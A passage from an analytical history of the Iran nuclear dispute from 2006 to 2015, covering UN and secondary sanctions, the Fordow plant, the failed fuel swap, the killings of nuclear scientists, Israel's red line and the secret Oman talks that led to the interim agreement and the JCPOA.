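| 2006 | UN demands a halt to enrichment (July); first round of UN sanctions (December) | | First small cascade enriches uranium (April) |
| 2007 | Second UN round (March) | Disputed death of a physicist (January) | Main plant at Natanz starts up |
| 2008 | Third UN round (March) | | |
| 2009 | | | Western leaders reveal Fordow (September) |
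| 2010 | Fourth UN round (June); US law on foreign banks (July) | One killed (January); one killed, one wounded (November) | 20 per cent enrichment begins (February) |
| 2011 | US law on oil payments (December) | One killed (July) | Fordow begins enriching (December) |
| 2012 | SWIFT cut-off (March); EU oil embargo (July) | One killed (January) | Stock of 20 per cent uranium grows |
| 2013 | US rule traps oil money abroad (February) | | About 19,000 centrifuges installed (November) |

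### UN sanctions and the plant at Fordow

The Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, as the Europeans had in 2003. When Iran refused, Resolution 1737 of December 2006 banned the sale of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to the country and froze the foreign assets of listed people and firms. Further resolutions in March 2007 and March 2008 lengthened the list, banned Iranian arms exports and restricted travel by listed people. Russia and China could veto any resolution and had business in Iran to protect, so none of these measures restricted Iran's oil sales.

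Iran responded to the 2007 round of sanctions by giving IAEA inspectors less information. Days after the vote, it announced that it would stop following the early-notice rule for new plants, which it had accepted in 2003, and return to the older 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site, in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* puts the plant under about 80 meters of rock and soil. Iran said the project began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite pictures of building work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Either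 way, work began before Stuxnet had damaged enough machines for anyone in Iran to notice, so Fordow was not a response to the worm. Iran told the agency that it had wanted a fallback because of growing threats to bomb Natanz. If that is true, the threat of air strikes helped to produce a plant that most air forces could not destroy.

Western governments argued that Fordow was the wrong size for a civilian plant. Iran designed it for 2,976 centrifuges. Judging by output at Natanz in 2013, a working IR-1 supplied about 0.7 SWU a year, so a full Fordow would supply about 2,100. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year, which would take Fordow almost half a century. But starting from reactor fuel at 5 per cent, the same plant could make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about seven months. Iran also gave the plant a different purpose in each of four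 successive design declarations, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2013).

### The failed fuel swap

Iran has a small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. It runs on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, and by 2009 the fuel that Argentina had supplied in the 1990s was running low. In October the United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium hexafluoride abroad in one shipment. Russia would enrich it further and France would turn it into about 120 kg of reactor fuel.

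Iran had made 1,763 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by the end of that month. The shipment would have left it about 560 kg, containing about 380 kg of uranium. Making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 890 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, if the waste is at the natural enrichment level. At its 2009 rate, Iran would have needed most of a year to rebuild the stock, and the United States hoped to use that time for wider talks.

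Iran's negotiators at first accepted the idea, but politicians in Tehran attacked it, including reformists who had just accused Ahmadinejad of stealing the June election. They objected that Iran would hand over its main bargaining asset at once and then wait a year for fuel from governments it did not trust. Tehran asked to exchange the uranium in batches on Iranian soil. That would have left much of it in Iran for longer, and Washington refused. In February 2010 Iran began making uranium enriched to 20 per cent itself at the Natanz pilot plant.

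The presidents of Brazil and Iran and the prime minister of Turkey revived the swap on 17 May 2010. Iran would send the 1,200 kg to Turkey, which would hold it until the fuel arrived. But Iran's stockpile had by then grown to 2,427 kg. The remainder would have contained about 830 kg of uranium, close to enough for one bomb, and Iran planned to keep enriching to 20 per cent. The next day Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, announced that Russia and China had agreed to a new sanctions resolution. The Council passed it as Resolution 1929 on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

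Washington was right about the numbers, but Brazil also had a fair complaint. In April Obama had written to President Lula da Silva that shipping out 1,200 kg of uranium, to be held in Turkey, would be a useful step. Even on the May terms, half of Iran's stock would have left the country. Instead Iran kept all of it, and by November 2013 it had made 410 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20 per cent. The United States gained a fourth round of UN sanctions, which gave the European Union political cover for much harsher measures of its own. Pressure seems to have prevented a deal here, though the deal was modest and Iran might not have honored it.

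### How secondary sanctions work

Ordinary American sanctions apply to Americans, who had traded little with Iran since the 1990s. Secondary sanctions let the United States shut foreign companies out of the American market for dealing with Iran, even if they broke no law of their own country. Congress passed the first of these against Iran in 1996, aimed at foreign investors in its oil fields, and widened them greatly from 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran*.

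The most powerful version worked through banks. Oil buyers mostly pay in dollars, and a foreign bank without US branches usually settles dollar payments through an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. A US law of July 2010 ordered the Treasury to close these accounts to any foreign bank that did significant business with listed Iranian banks or with the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that controls much of Iran's economy. Foreign banks had to choose between Iranian customers and access to the dollar, and almost all of them readily chose the dollar.

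The Treasury rarely had to carry out the threat. Its officials approached 145 banks in 60 countries and persuaded at least 80 to stop handling Iranian transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018). The Treasury imposed its first penalties under the 2010 law only in July 2012, on China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. It lifted the penalty on Elaf ten months later, after the bank cut back its Iranian business. American authorities also collected settlements from banks that had secretly moved Iranian money through the United States, including $619 million from the Dutch bank ING in June 2012.

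A second law, passed in December 2011, applied the same threat to oil payments through Iran's central bank. It exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil, but those countries had to keep cutting to stay exempt. Japan and ten EU countries received exemptions in March 2012, and China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Taiwan followed by the end of June. From February 2013, another rule required buyers to pay into accounts in their own countries. Iran could spend the money there, mostly on local goods, but could not bring it home.

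The European Union went further in March 2012, when it barred SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. On 1 July the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. The table below uses figures from the Congressional Research Service, in barrels a day. Its second column is an average for January 2014 to January 2016, when an interim agreement held exports at roughly the level to which sanctions had already reduced them.

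| Buyer | 2011 | Under sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600,000 | Negligible |
| China | 550,000 | 410,000 |
| Japan | 325,000 | 190,000 |
| India | 320,000 | 190,000 |
| South Korea | 230,000 | 130,000 |
| Turkey | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| All others | 280,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.06 million |

Europe's embargo accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in Iran's oil exports. China cut its purchases by only a quarter and became by far the largest customer. Iran's oil revenue dropped from $120 billion in 2011 to about $35 billion in 2013, and the rial lost about 56 per cent of its value on the open market between January 2012 and January 2014. Outside estimates put inflation at 50 to 70 per cent, well above the official rate. Car production fell by about 60 per cent in two years.

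Estimates of the damage to the whole economy vary more. Jacob Lew, then the US Treasury secretary, said in 2015 that Iran's output was 15 to 20 per cent smaller than it would have been without sanctions. The Congressional Research Service states that the economy shrank by 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2015. That is hard to reconcile with Lew's figure, because four such years would cut output by almost a third, even before counting lost growth. The 9 per cent may be a misprint for a two-year total. Some of the harm also came from Iran's own policies, because Ahmadinejad's government had replaced fuel subsidies with monthly cash payments that it struggled to finance.

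None of this stopped Iran from enriching uranium. By November 2012 it had made 7,611 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program*, and a year later the total was 10,357 kg. Iran produced about 2,750 kg in the hardest year of sanctions, more than in its first three years of enrichment. The program cost little compared with oil revenue, and the government protected it. The UN's ban on nuclear supplies may have mattered more to the engineers. Iran had trouble buying the carbon fiber and special steel that better centrifuges need, which is one reason it relied for so long on the IR-1. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many advanced machines it would have built with free access to suppliers.

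Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but American law made it unclear what Iran would get in return for concessions. The 2010 banking penalties would end only if the president certified that Iran had dismantled its programs for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and no longer qualified for the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Iran could have given up every centrifuge without meeting the second condition. The president could waive the penalties, but a waiver could lapse. This is a clear case of Pauly's assurance dilemma. Congress wrote the conditions broadly to make the pressure look lasting, which made any promise to lift it less credible.

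Iran and the P5+1 met in Istanbul, Baghdad and Moscow in 2012 and twice in Almaty in early 2013. The P5+1 asked Iran to stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, ship out its stockpile of that uranium and shut Fordow. In return they offered reactor fuel and aircraft parts at Baghdad, and some relief from sanctions on trade in gold and petrochemicals at Almaty. They did not offer to lift the oil and banking sanctions, which hurt Iran most. Iran wanted those lifted and its right to enrich recognized, and the talks stalled. Judging whether sanctions brought Iran to the later agreement requires looking at the secret talks that were then beginning in Oman.

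### The killings

A remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a particle physicist at the University of Tehran, outside his home on 12 January 2010. He was the first of the four scientists to die. On 29 November 2010 motorcyclists stuck bombs to two cars in Tehran. One killed Majid Shahriari, an expert on how neutrons move through matter, and the other injured Fereydoon Abbasi, a nuclear physicist, and his wife. In July 2011 gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in front of his home. On 11 January 2012 a magnetic bomb on his car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a 32-year-old whom Iranian media described as an official at Natanz.

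Some counts are higher. UPI (2012) reported that assassins had killed five scientists since 2007. The fifth is presumably Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in Shiraz in January 2007. Early reports blamed fumes from a gas fire. A private intelligence company later blamed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and his sister blamed the Revolutionary Guards. The evidence for any of these explanations is thin.

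Israel has neither confirmed nor denied killing the others, but most of the available evidence points to it. Western intelligence sources told *Time* magazine that the Mossad had targeted Ahmadi Roshan, according to Haaretz's *Western intelligence sources tell Time Magazine Israel's Mossad targeted Iranian scientist* (2012). In February 2012 American officials told NBC News that Israel was working on the killings with the People's Mujahedin (MEK), the exiled group whose political wing had revealed Natanz. They said the Obama administration knew of the campaign but had no part in it, as The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations* reported. The MEK called the allegation against it "absolutely false". Clinton "categorically" denied any American involvement in violence inside Iran, according to Marquardt (2012), in *U.S. Denies Role in Iranian Nuclear Scientist's Assassination*.

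Iran's own evidence is less useful. Iran arrested a group of alleged Israeli agents and in 2012 hanged one of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, after he confessed on television. Western officials reportedly believed his confession was genuine. But Iranian television also presented Maziyar Ebrahimi as one of the killers, and he was innocent. After his release, he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

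In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a bomb on an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi seriously injured a diplomat's wife, and police found another on an embassy car in Georgia. The New Delhi attacker, like the attackers in Tehran, used a motorcycle and a magnetic bomb. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that Iran had any role, according to JTA's *Iran denies part in recent attacks in letter to Security Council* (2012). But Indian police named Iranian suspects, and most outside analysts treat the attacks as retaliation.

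Iran also blamed the inspectors. In November 2011 its envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that the agency's latest report had exposed Iranian scientists to assassination by printing their names (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). But three of the four men were already dead when the report came out, and it named only Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan, whom the Security Council had publicly listed in 2007.

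After Ahmadi Roshan's death, an Iranian diplomat told the UN that the killers had probably used the Security Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. He said Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors, but the agency's spokeswoman answered, "We do not know him", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*. The charge about the list is slightly more plausible, because the Council had named Abbasi in 2007. But the governments that proposed names for the list already had the intelligence behind them, so they would have learned nothing new from it.

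No public evidence shows that the IAEA leaked names, but the suspicion gave Iran a reason, or a pretext, to keep its scientists away from inspectors. It had already refused to let the agency interview Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organization in 2011, raised the accusation at the agency's conference in September 2012. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) reports his claim that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow on 17 August and that an inspector had asked for an unannounced visit within hours. The United States Institute of Peace noted that nobody had verified the explosions and that the IAEA's next report mentioned no damage. Iran also complained, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012), that publishing centrifuge counts each quarter broke the agency's duty of confidentiality and let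 outside analysts use the figures almost at once.

The effect of the killings on the program is hard to measure. After the attacks of November 2010, Iran's ambassador wrote to the UN in *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010) that neither economic pressure nor terrorism would make Iran give up nuclear energy, and the centrifuge counts support his claim. But of the scientists killed, only Ahmadi Roshan is known to have worked at an enrichment plant. Shahriari's expertise in neutrons would have been useful to a weapons designer, and if the killers wanted to stop a future bomb project, centrifuge counts would not show whether they succeeded. The killings came after the last weapons work that the IAEA knew of, and may have frightened people away from resuming it. They may also have persuaded Iran's leaders that their enemies would attack regardless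 of what Iran agreed to. The killings reportedly stopped in 2013, after the United States, which was trying to negotiate with Iran, pressed Israel to end them.

### Israel's red line

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He said that Iran must not finish what he called the second stage of enrichment, making enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, and warned that at its current pace it would do so by the following spring or summer. He did not give a figure in kilograms, but analysts took the limit to be about 240 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20 per cent. That amount contains some 162 kg of uranium, from which a plant could extract 25 kg of uranium-235 at weapons grade, leaving waste that is still about 5 per cent uranium-235.

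Iran made more than 240 kg but never held that much as gas, because it fed part of each quarter's output into a workshop at Isfahan that turned the gas into oxide for reactor fuel. The IAEA's quarterly figures, in kilograms of hexafluoride, show this.

| Report | Total made at 20 per cent | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
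| May 2013 | 324 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

Without any conversion, Iran would have crossed the line around the end of 2012. It kept making 38 to 49 kg of gas a quarter, but the amount it added to its stock fell from 44 kg in the quarter of the speech to 32, then 15, then 4, before rising to 10. Iran seems to have adjusted the conversion rate to keep the total under 200 kg.

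Iran may have had other reasons for converting the gas. It had been doing so since before the speech, and had already used nearly 100 kg by August 2012. It also needed some reactor fuel, but not nearly this much. The 116 kg that Argentina supplied had lasted the Tehran reactor about 17 years, so the uranium in 410 kg of hexafluoride would have kept it running for about 40. Iran has never said that it respected Netanyahu's line. It may equally have feared the United States, or wanted to avoid a crisis before its presidential election in June 2013. Still, the numbers fit deliberate restraint better than they fit the needs of one small reactor. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, said in October 2012 that the conversion had delayed Israel's decision on whether to attack by eight to ten months.

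If the threat did work, it was probably because it was narrow. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching, which would have meant a public surrender. Netanyahu's line required only that one stockpile stay below a certain size. Iran could comply quietly and keep its plants running, and Israel could confirm its compliance every quarter from inspectors' reports. The line also implied that Israel would hold off as long as Iran stayed below it, an assurance that neither the sanctions nor the killings offered.

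The restraint was also narrow, because Iran expanded almost everything else while it held its 20 per cent gas below the line. Davenport's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* reported that Iran finished filling Fordow in late 2012, adding 644 centrifuges in one quarter. In early 2013 it began installing the IR-2m, a newer model that can do several times the work of an IR-1. By November it had 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms at Natanz and 2,710 IR-1s at Fordow, a total of 19,138 apart from the pilot plant. About half were enriching uranium. If Iran had run them all, and if each IR-2m supplied around 4 SWU a year, it could have gone from 5 per cent uranium to enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in less than a month, without touching its 20 per cent stock. That route had become almost as short as the one through 20 per cent uranium, which the red line limited. Given time, Iran could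 also have turned the oxide back into gas.

Expansion slowed only in the second half of 2013. Hassan Rouhani, the former nuclear negotiator, had won the June election on a promise to end Iran's isolation, and he took office in August. Between the IAEA's August and November reports, Iran added four centrifuges at Natanz and none at Fordow. The Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) called this a political decision to pause and warned that Iran could nearly double its operating centrifuges if talks failed.

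## From secret talks in Oman to the 2015 agreement

While the public talks between Iran and the P5+1 stalled in 2012 and early 2013, Iranian and American officials met secretly in Oman, whose ruler, Sultan Qaboos, had good relations with both governments. These meetings led to an interim agreement in November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), and then to the JCPOA in July 2015. People from both sides have since given conflicting accounts of who conceded what, and when. The order of events is the best evidence of whether pressure produced the agreement.

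### The channel through Oman

Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister at the time, says he first heard in the late summer of 2011 that Washington wanted direct talks. Al-Monitor's *Salehi reveals new details of secret US, Iran back channel* (2015) notes that Oman was then mediating over prisoners, including two American hikers whom Iran freed that September. An Omani official followed up with a handwritten letter, which Salehi did not take seriously. In an interview translated by MEMRI, a Washington institute, he says he eventually replied through an Iranian shipping executive with four demands, including that the Security Council close Iran's file and that the United States recognize Iran's right to enrich uranium. The reply was that the Americans could easily settle all four.

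Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, made the final decisions on nuclear policy. He distrusted the Americans but allowed the talks on condition that they dealt only with the nuclear issue, aimed for quick results and pursued Iran's right to enrich uranium, according to Esfandiari (2015) in *Senior Iranian Official Reveals Details About Secret Talks With U.S.* John Kerry, who then chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, met Qaboos in December 2011 to open the channel, according to the former American diplomat Stuart Eizenstat in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*.

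The two sides first met in Muscat, Oman's capital, in July 2012. Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Hillary Clinton, told the Harvard Kennedy School that Obama and Clinton sent him to that meeting. Salehi remembers William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, leading the American team, but Burns dates his own first trip to March 2013. The meeting failed over enrichment. The Americans said Iran could import enriched uranium but not make it, and Iran, which had lost its foreign supply after the revolution, refused to depend on others again. Salehi then had trouble getting agreement in Tehran to send a team back, and the Americans asked to wait until after their November election.

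The two sides met again eight months after their first meeting, just after the P5+1 talks in Almaty. Al-Monitor reported that two members of the American delegation flew secretly from Almaty to a beachfront villa in Oman, where Burns and Sullivan joined them from Washington. Burns told the Iranians that the United States would accept limited enrichment in Iran if Iran took serious steps to show that its program was peaceful. Robert Einhorn, who was on the team, later told Al-Monitor (2014) that this was "not a specific quid pro quo". The Iranian envoy, Ali Asghar Khaji, objected to talk of carrots and sticks and said that Iranians were not donkeys. He insisted that Washington formally recognize a right to enrich, and Burns refused.

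Salehi says Qaboos then wrote to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad that the American representative had recognized Iran's right to enrich, and sent Obama a copy. Both accounts may be honest. Washington had agreed to tolerate a program whose size it could negotiate, while Tehran wanted a right that did not depend on American consent. Qaboos was eager to keep them talking, so he had reason to blur the difference. Another Iranian official claims that Kerry had already conceded the right in a letter before the talks began. This is hard to reconcile with Salehi's account, in which Khaji was still demanding recognition at the second meeting as a condition for negotiating. The American shift most likely dates from March 2013.

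Khamenei's office then halted the talks until after Iran's presidential election in June. Between July 2012 and that summer, the two sides mostly waited for each other's elections, while Iran installed thousands more centrifuges.

### The interim agreement

Hassan Rouhani won the election and took office in August. Salehi told him about the channel and recalls that Rouhani "couldn't believe it". Rouhani made Mohammad Javad Zarif, a diplomat who had studied in the United States, his foreign minister and exchanged letters with Obama. Four more secret meetings then produced much of the interim agreement, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer (2013).

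The Iranians accepted early on that there would be a short freeze followed by a full settlement. The two sides argued longer about money. Iran wanted access to $18 billion of its oil revenue trapped in foreign banks, and the Americans offered at most $4 billion. The Iranians also asked whether Obama could deliver any relief, since Congress had written many of the sanctions. Burns told them the United States would stick to its commitments "scrupulously".

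By October the Americans and Iranians had a draft, and the Americans told the rest of the P5+1 about the secret channel. Several of their partners resented not having been told earlier. In Geneva in early November, France objected that the text was too lenient, partly because of the reactor Iran was building at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. The group toughened the draft, and Zarif warned Kerry, by then secretary of state, that Tehran might reject it. Iran and the P5+1 reached agreement at four in the morning on 24 November 2013.

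Under the JPOA, Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent and had to dilute its remaining 20 per cent gas or convert it to oxide. It could go on making low-enriched uranium but had to convert the new output to oxide too. It could not install more centrifuges, use its IR-2m machines for enrichment or fuel the Arak reactor. About half the centrifuges at Natanz and three-quarters of those at Fordow had to stay off, but Iran had not yet started these machines, so this part of the freeze did little to reduce production. The agreement also let inspectors visit both enrichment plants every day and gave them access to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops.

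In return Iran received relief worth about $7 billion over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own oil money, and a promise of no new nuclear sanctions in that time. Burns (2015), in *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, calls this "a very modest sanctions relief". The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, and Iran's oil exports stayed near their reduced level. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that diluting the 20 per cent uranium would lengthen Iran's breakout time from between 1 and 1.6 months to about two. That gain is small, but breakout time had shortened during every earlier round of talks, and the freeze prevented that.

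The text left open whether Iran had a right to enrich, and said only that a final settlement could include a "mutually defined enrichment program". Zarif announced that it protected Iran's right, and Kerry replied that no such right existed. Acton blames similar ambiguity for the failure of the 2003 suspension, but in 2003 the two sides disagreed about what Iran had to stop doing. In 2013 they settled that in detail and left only the question of a right to enrich unresolved, and the agreement held.

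A smaller first step also made promises easier to believe. Obama could release oil money and suspend some penalties on his own authority, so Iran did not have to count on Congress. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns says that going straight to a full settlement would probably have been impossible. Critics predicted that Iran would cheat or that the sanctions would collapse, but neither happened in the following year and a half. In *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* (2025), Corey Hinderstein also credits the interim steps with preparing the way for the larger deal.

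### Bargaining under pressure

In the second stage, the Americans wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year, long enough to organize a response, possibly a military one. This goal limited how many centrifuges they could accept. With no stockpile of enriched uranium, a plant needs about 5,400 SWU to make material for one bomb, so a one-year breakout time would allow some 7,700 IR-1s, each producing 0.7 SWU a year. Any enriched uranium left in the country would lower that number. Iran had more than twice as many machines installed and wanted to add more, as Khamenei said publicly in July 2014. American scientists calculated breakout times partly from intelligence they could not show the Iranians, which caused more friction.

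The parties missed their deadlines in July and November 2014. By the end of that year Kerry had persuaded Zarif that Washington would not sign any deal that allowed a breakout time of less than a year. The two governments then brought in Salehi, who now headed Iran's atomic energy organization, and Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary. Both were physicists with ties to MIT, and they could work through the technical trade-offs directly.

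Opponents of the talks were meanwhile trying to change or stop them. In December 2013 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill that would impose new sanctions if the talks failed or Iran broke its promises. Supporters said it would strengthen the American negotiating position, but the Iranians said it would end the talks, and Obama promised to veto it. The bill never came to a vote. Sanctions that Iran could avoid by complying would normally help a negotiator, but these would have come from the same Congress whose consent Iran needed for lasting relief. The bill would therefore have made the threat of sanctions more credible but the promise of relief less credible, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma.

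Washington also reportedly pressed Israel to stop killing Iranian scientists. The last of the four killed from 2010 to 2012 had died six months before the first Oman meeting, so the request mainly served to prevent another killing during the talks. In the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 3*, Rhodes, then one of Obama's deputy national security advisers, says the administration had nothing to do with the killings and learned of them "like everybody else did". American officials told NBC in 2012 that the administration knew about the campaign, so one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete. Rhodes found Israel useful as a "bad cop" but complained that it kept trying to derail the diplomacy.

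Israel did not take part in the talks, and American officials accused it of spying on them and passing what it learned to members of Congress. In June 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that it had found advanced spying software at venues linked to the negotiations. The software resembled an earlier program that shared code with Stuxnet. Israel denied spying on the talks and denied any involvement with the software.

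On 3 March 2015 Benjamin Netanyahu told a joint meeting of Congress that the emerging deal was a bad one. Rhodes writes that Netanyahu wanted it to cover Iran's missiles, end its support for armed groups and restrict its nuclear program permanently, and argues that Iran would never have agreed to all that. Days later 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement. In *How We Got the Iran Deal*, Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, writes that her counterparts sometimes asked how they could be sure a deal would survive the 2016 election. She says she answered by asking what would happen if Iranian hardliners regained power, which usually ended the discussion. Her reply was fair, but it didn't assure them that the deal would last, and she admits that she expected the main danger to come from Iranian violations.

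The administration also made threats. Eizenstat writes that it revealed a bomb able to penetrate Fordow's defenses, and he considers this effective leverage. The Pentagon had discussed such a bomb publicly for years, so the administration probably revealed new evidence that the bomb would work against Fordow. No Iranian participant has credited the threat with changing Tehran's position. It may still have made Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain to survive bombing, less valuable, and Iran did agree to stop enriching there.

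Negotiators announced a framework in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April. Their joint statement, quoted in a Brookings analysis of Iran's concessions, said that Iran would limit its enrichment capacity, enrichment level and stockpile "for specified durations" and would enrich only at Natanz. Iran thereby gave up most of the expansion it had achieved since 2006, at least for some years. The Americans dropped their demand for an end to enrichment and accepted that the limits would expire. In the *New York Times* that day, Burns (2015) defended the exchange, arguing that "we can't wish or bomb away the basic know-how" Iran had acquired.

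The last round opened in Vienna on 27 June. The Nation's *Behind the Scenes* recounts that press reports at the time expected trouble. Days earlier, Khamenei had set out demands in a speech that seemed to leave his negotiators little room. The parties still reached an agreement on 14 July, two weeks late. It left some technical questions for later. Hinderstein notes, for example, that it did not settle which kinds of reactor fuel would count toward Iran's uranium cap, but set up a procedure for deciding this in which the United States had a veto.

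### Why the two sides agreed

Obama said that sanctions had convinced Iran's leaders to change course. Burns makes a similar case, noting that by early 2013 Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by half. Eizenstat adds, plausibly, that Rouhani persuaded Khamenei that the mass protests of 2009 might return without sanctions relief. Negotiation also made the sanctions harsher. Burns says that the American willingness to talk helped win the cooperation of other governments, which the sanctions needed. Rhodes more bluntly describes the 2009 fuel swap as a deliberate test whose failure would serve as a pretext for harsher measures. An opinion article from Common Dreams (2015) concludes that the early diplomacy was mostly a way to build pressure. That goes too far for the Oman channel, in which Washington made a real concession, but it helps explain why Khamenei doubted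 American offers.

The dates do not support the claim that the severe sanctions of 2012 brought Iran to the table. The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table* points out that Iran agreed in January 2012 to meet the P5+1 again, nearly two weeks before the European Union adopted its oil embargo and just after Western governments stopped insisting that Iran suspend enrichment first. Salehi dates the first contacts through Oman even earlier. But Congress had passed its law on oil payments in December 2011 and European ministers were openly discussing an embargo, so Iran may have been reacting to sanctions it could see coming. Iran also gave up very little by agreeing to meet.

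The timing is also awkward for the argument that sanctions led Iran to make concessions. The oil embargo took effect in July 2012, and for the next year Iran kept enriching to 20 per cent, filled Fordow with centrifuges and turned down the P5+1's offers. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center reports that Zarif has repeatedly called sanctions counterproductive because Iran added centrifuges and enlarged its stockpile under them. That growth does not prove that sanctions failed, since an oil embargo takes time to drain a government's reserves. Iran made concessions about 16 months after this embargo began, which is not an implausible delay.

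In a 2015 article for the LSE, Steven Hurst, a British scholar of American foreign policy, asks why Washington had to accept Iranian enrichment if sanctions were so effective. He concludes that sanctions alone can't explain Iran's change of policy. He is right that they did not achieve their stated aim. But a government under pressure can accept a smaller program and still refuse to abandon it, which is roughly what Iran did.

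Iran and the United States would probably not have reached an agreement without the American concession on enrichment. When Iran's envoys heard the offer in March 2013, they demanded more, and the talks made no further progress until after Iran's election. Rouhani had led Iran's negotiators in the talks that collapsed in 2005, when the Europeans would not accept any enrichment. In 2013, after Washington had accepted limited enrichment, his government agreed on a draft within about two months of his taking office. A moderate Iranian leadership was therefore not enough by itself. But the concession was not the only change since 2005, because by 2013 Iran also faced much harsher sanctions and had a far larger program.

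Rouhani's victory sped up talks that Khamenei had already approved under Ahmadinejad. Burns says the Iranians he met before the election were cautious and probably had no authority to go beyond exploring, whereas Zarif's deputies came to bargain. Hurst argues that the vote ended the hardliners' control of every major institution and that Khamenei backed the final deal largely for domestic reasons. Salehi, however, says the Americans were more eager during the earlier phase and raised their demands after Obama's second term began. He had opened the channel himself and may be defending his part in it, but he is also describing the period before Iran had agreed to anything, when an American negotiator could sound generous at little risk.

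The sanctions also affected the election. Rouhani campaigned on ending Iran's isolation, and voters who were losing their savings to inflation had an obvious reason to choose him. But he also won partly because the conservatives had split into rival camps. Without detailed evidence on why Iranians voted for him, we cannot say how much of the "Rouhani effect" came from the sanctions.

The growth of Iran's program mostly affected Washington's position. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the agreement, describes a race between sanctions and centrifuges that Obama feared he was losing. It says breakout time had shrunk to eight to 12 weeks by January 2013. This fits a rough calculation in which around 9,500 IR-1 centrifuges, each enriching at 0.7 SWU a year, would need a little over nine weeks to turn 5 per cent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Obama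 had planned to save the concession on enrichment for the end of the negotiations but decided to offer it at the start. A former official told NIAC's author that otherwise "we were headed toward … some sort of military conflict with Iran".

Israel's threats added to this fear. According to the Belfer Center article, Ehud Barak, Israel's former defense minister, has said of a strike on Iran, "We planned to do it." Classified American war games indicated that the United States would be unable to stay out of the conflict. Obama believed that bombing would delay Iran's program by three years at most and drive it deeper underground. The threat of an Israeli attack may therefore have moved Washington toward compromise at least as much as it moved Tehran.

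Trita Parsi, who founded NIAC, develops this account in a book that four former officials and scholars reviewed for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum. Three reviews were broadly favorable and one was not. The introduction to the reviews predicted that readers' opinions of the book would mostly depend on whether they liked the agreement. It also suggested that perhaps only an administration so unwilling to see the talks fail could have overcome the obstacles. This is in tension with Burns's view that negotiators must know when to walk away, though his team sometimes did.

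An essay from the University of Notre Dame treats the agreement as a classic case of sanctions pushing a country to bargain and their removal giving it a reason to sign. The order of events supports this better than any single-cause explanation, with two qualifications. Sanctions relief was valuable to Iran only because it could also keep enriching, and the other side was under pressure too. Sanctions, the American concession and Rouhani's election all came within about a year of one another, so a single case can't show how much each contributed. The evidence is weakest for sabotage. Neither Burns nor Salehi credits it in his account of the talks, and the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke were few compared with the thousands Iran had added by 2013.

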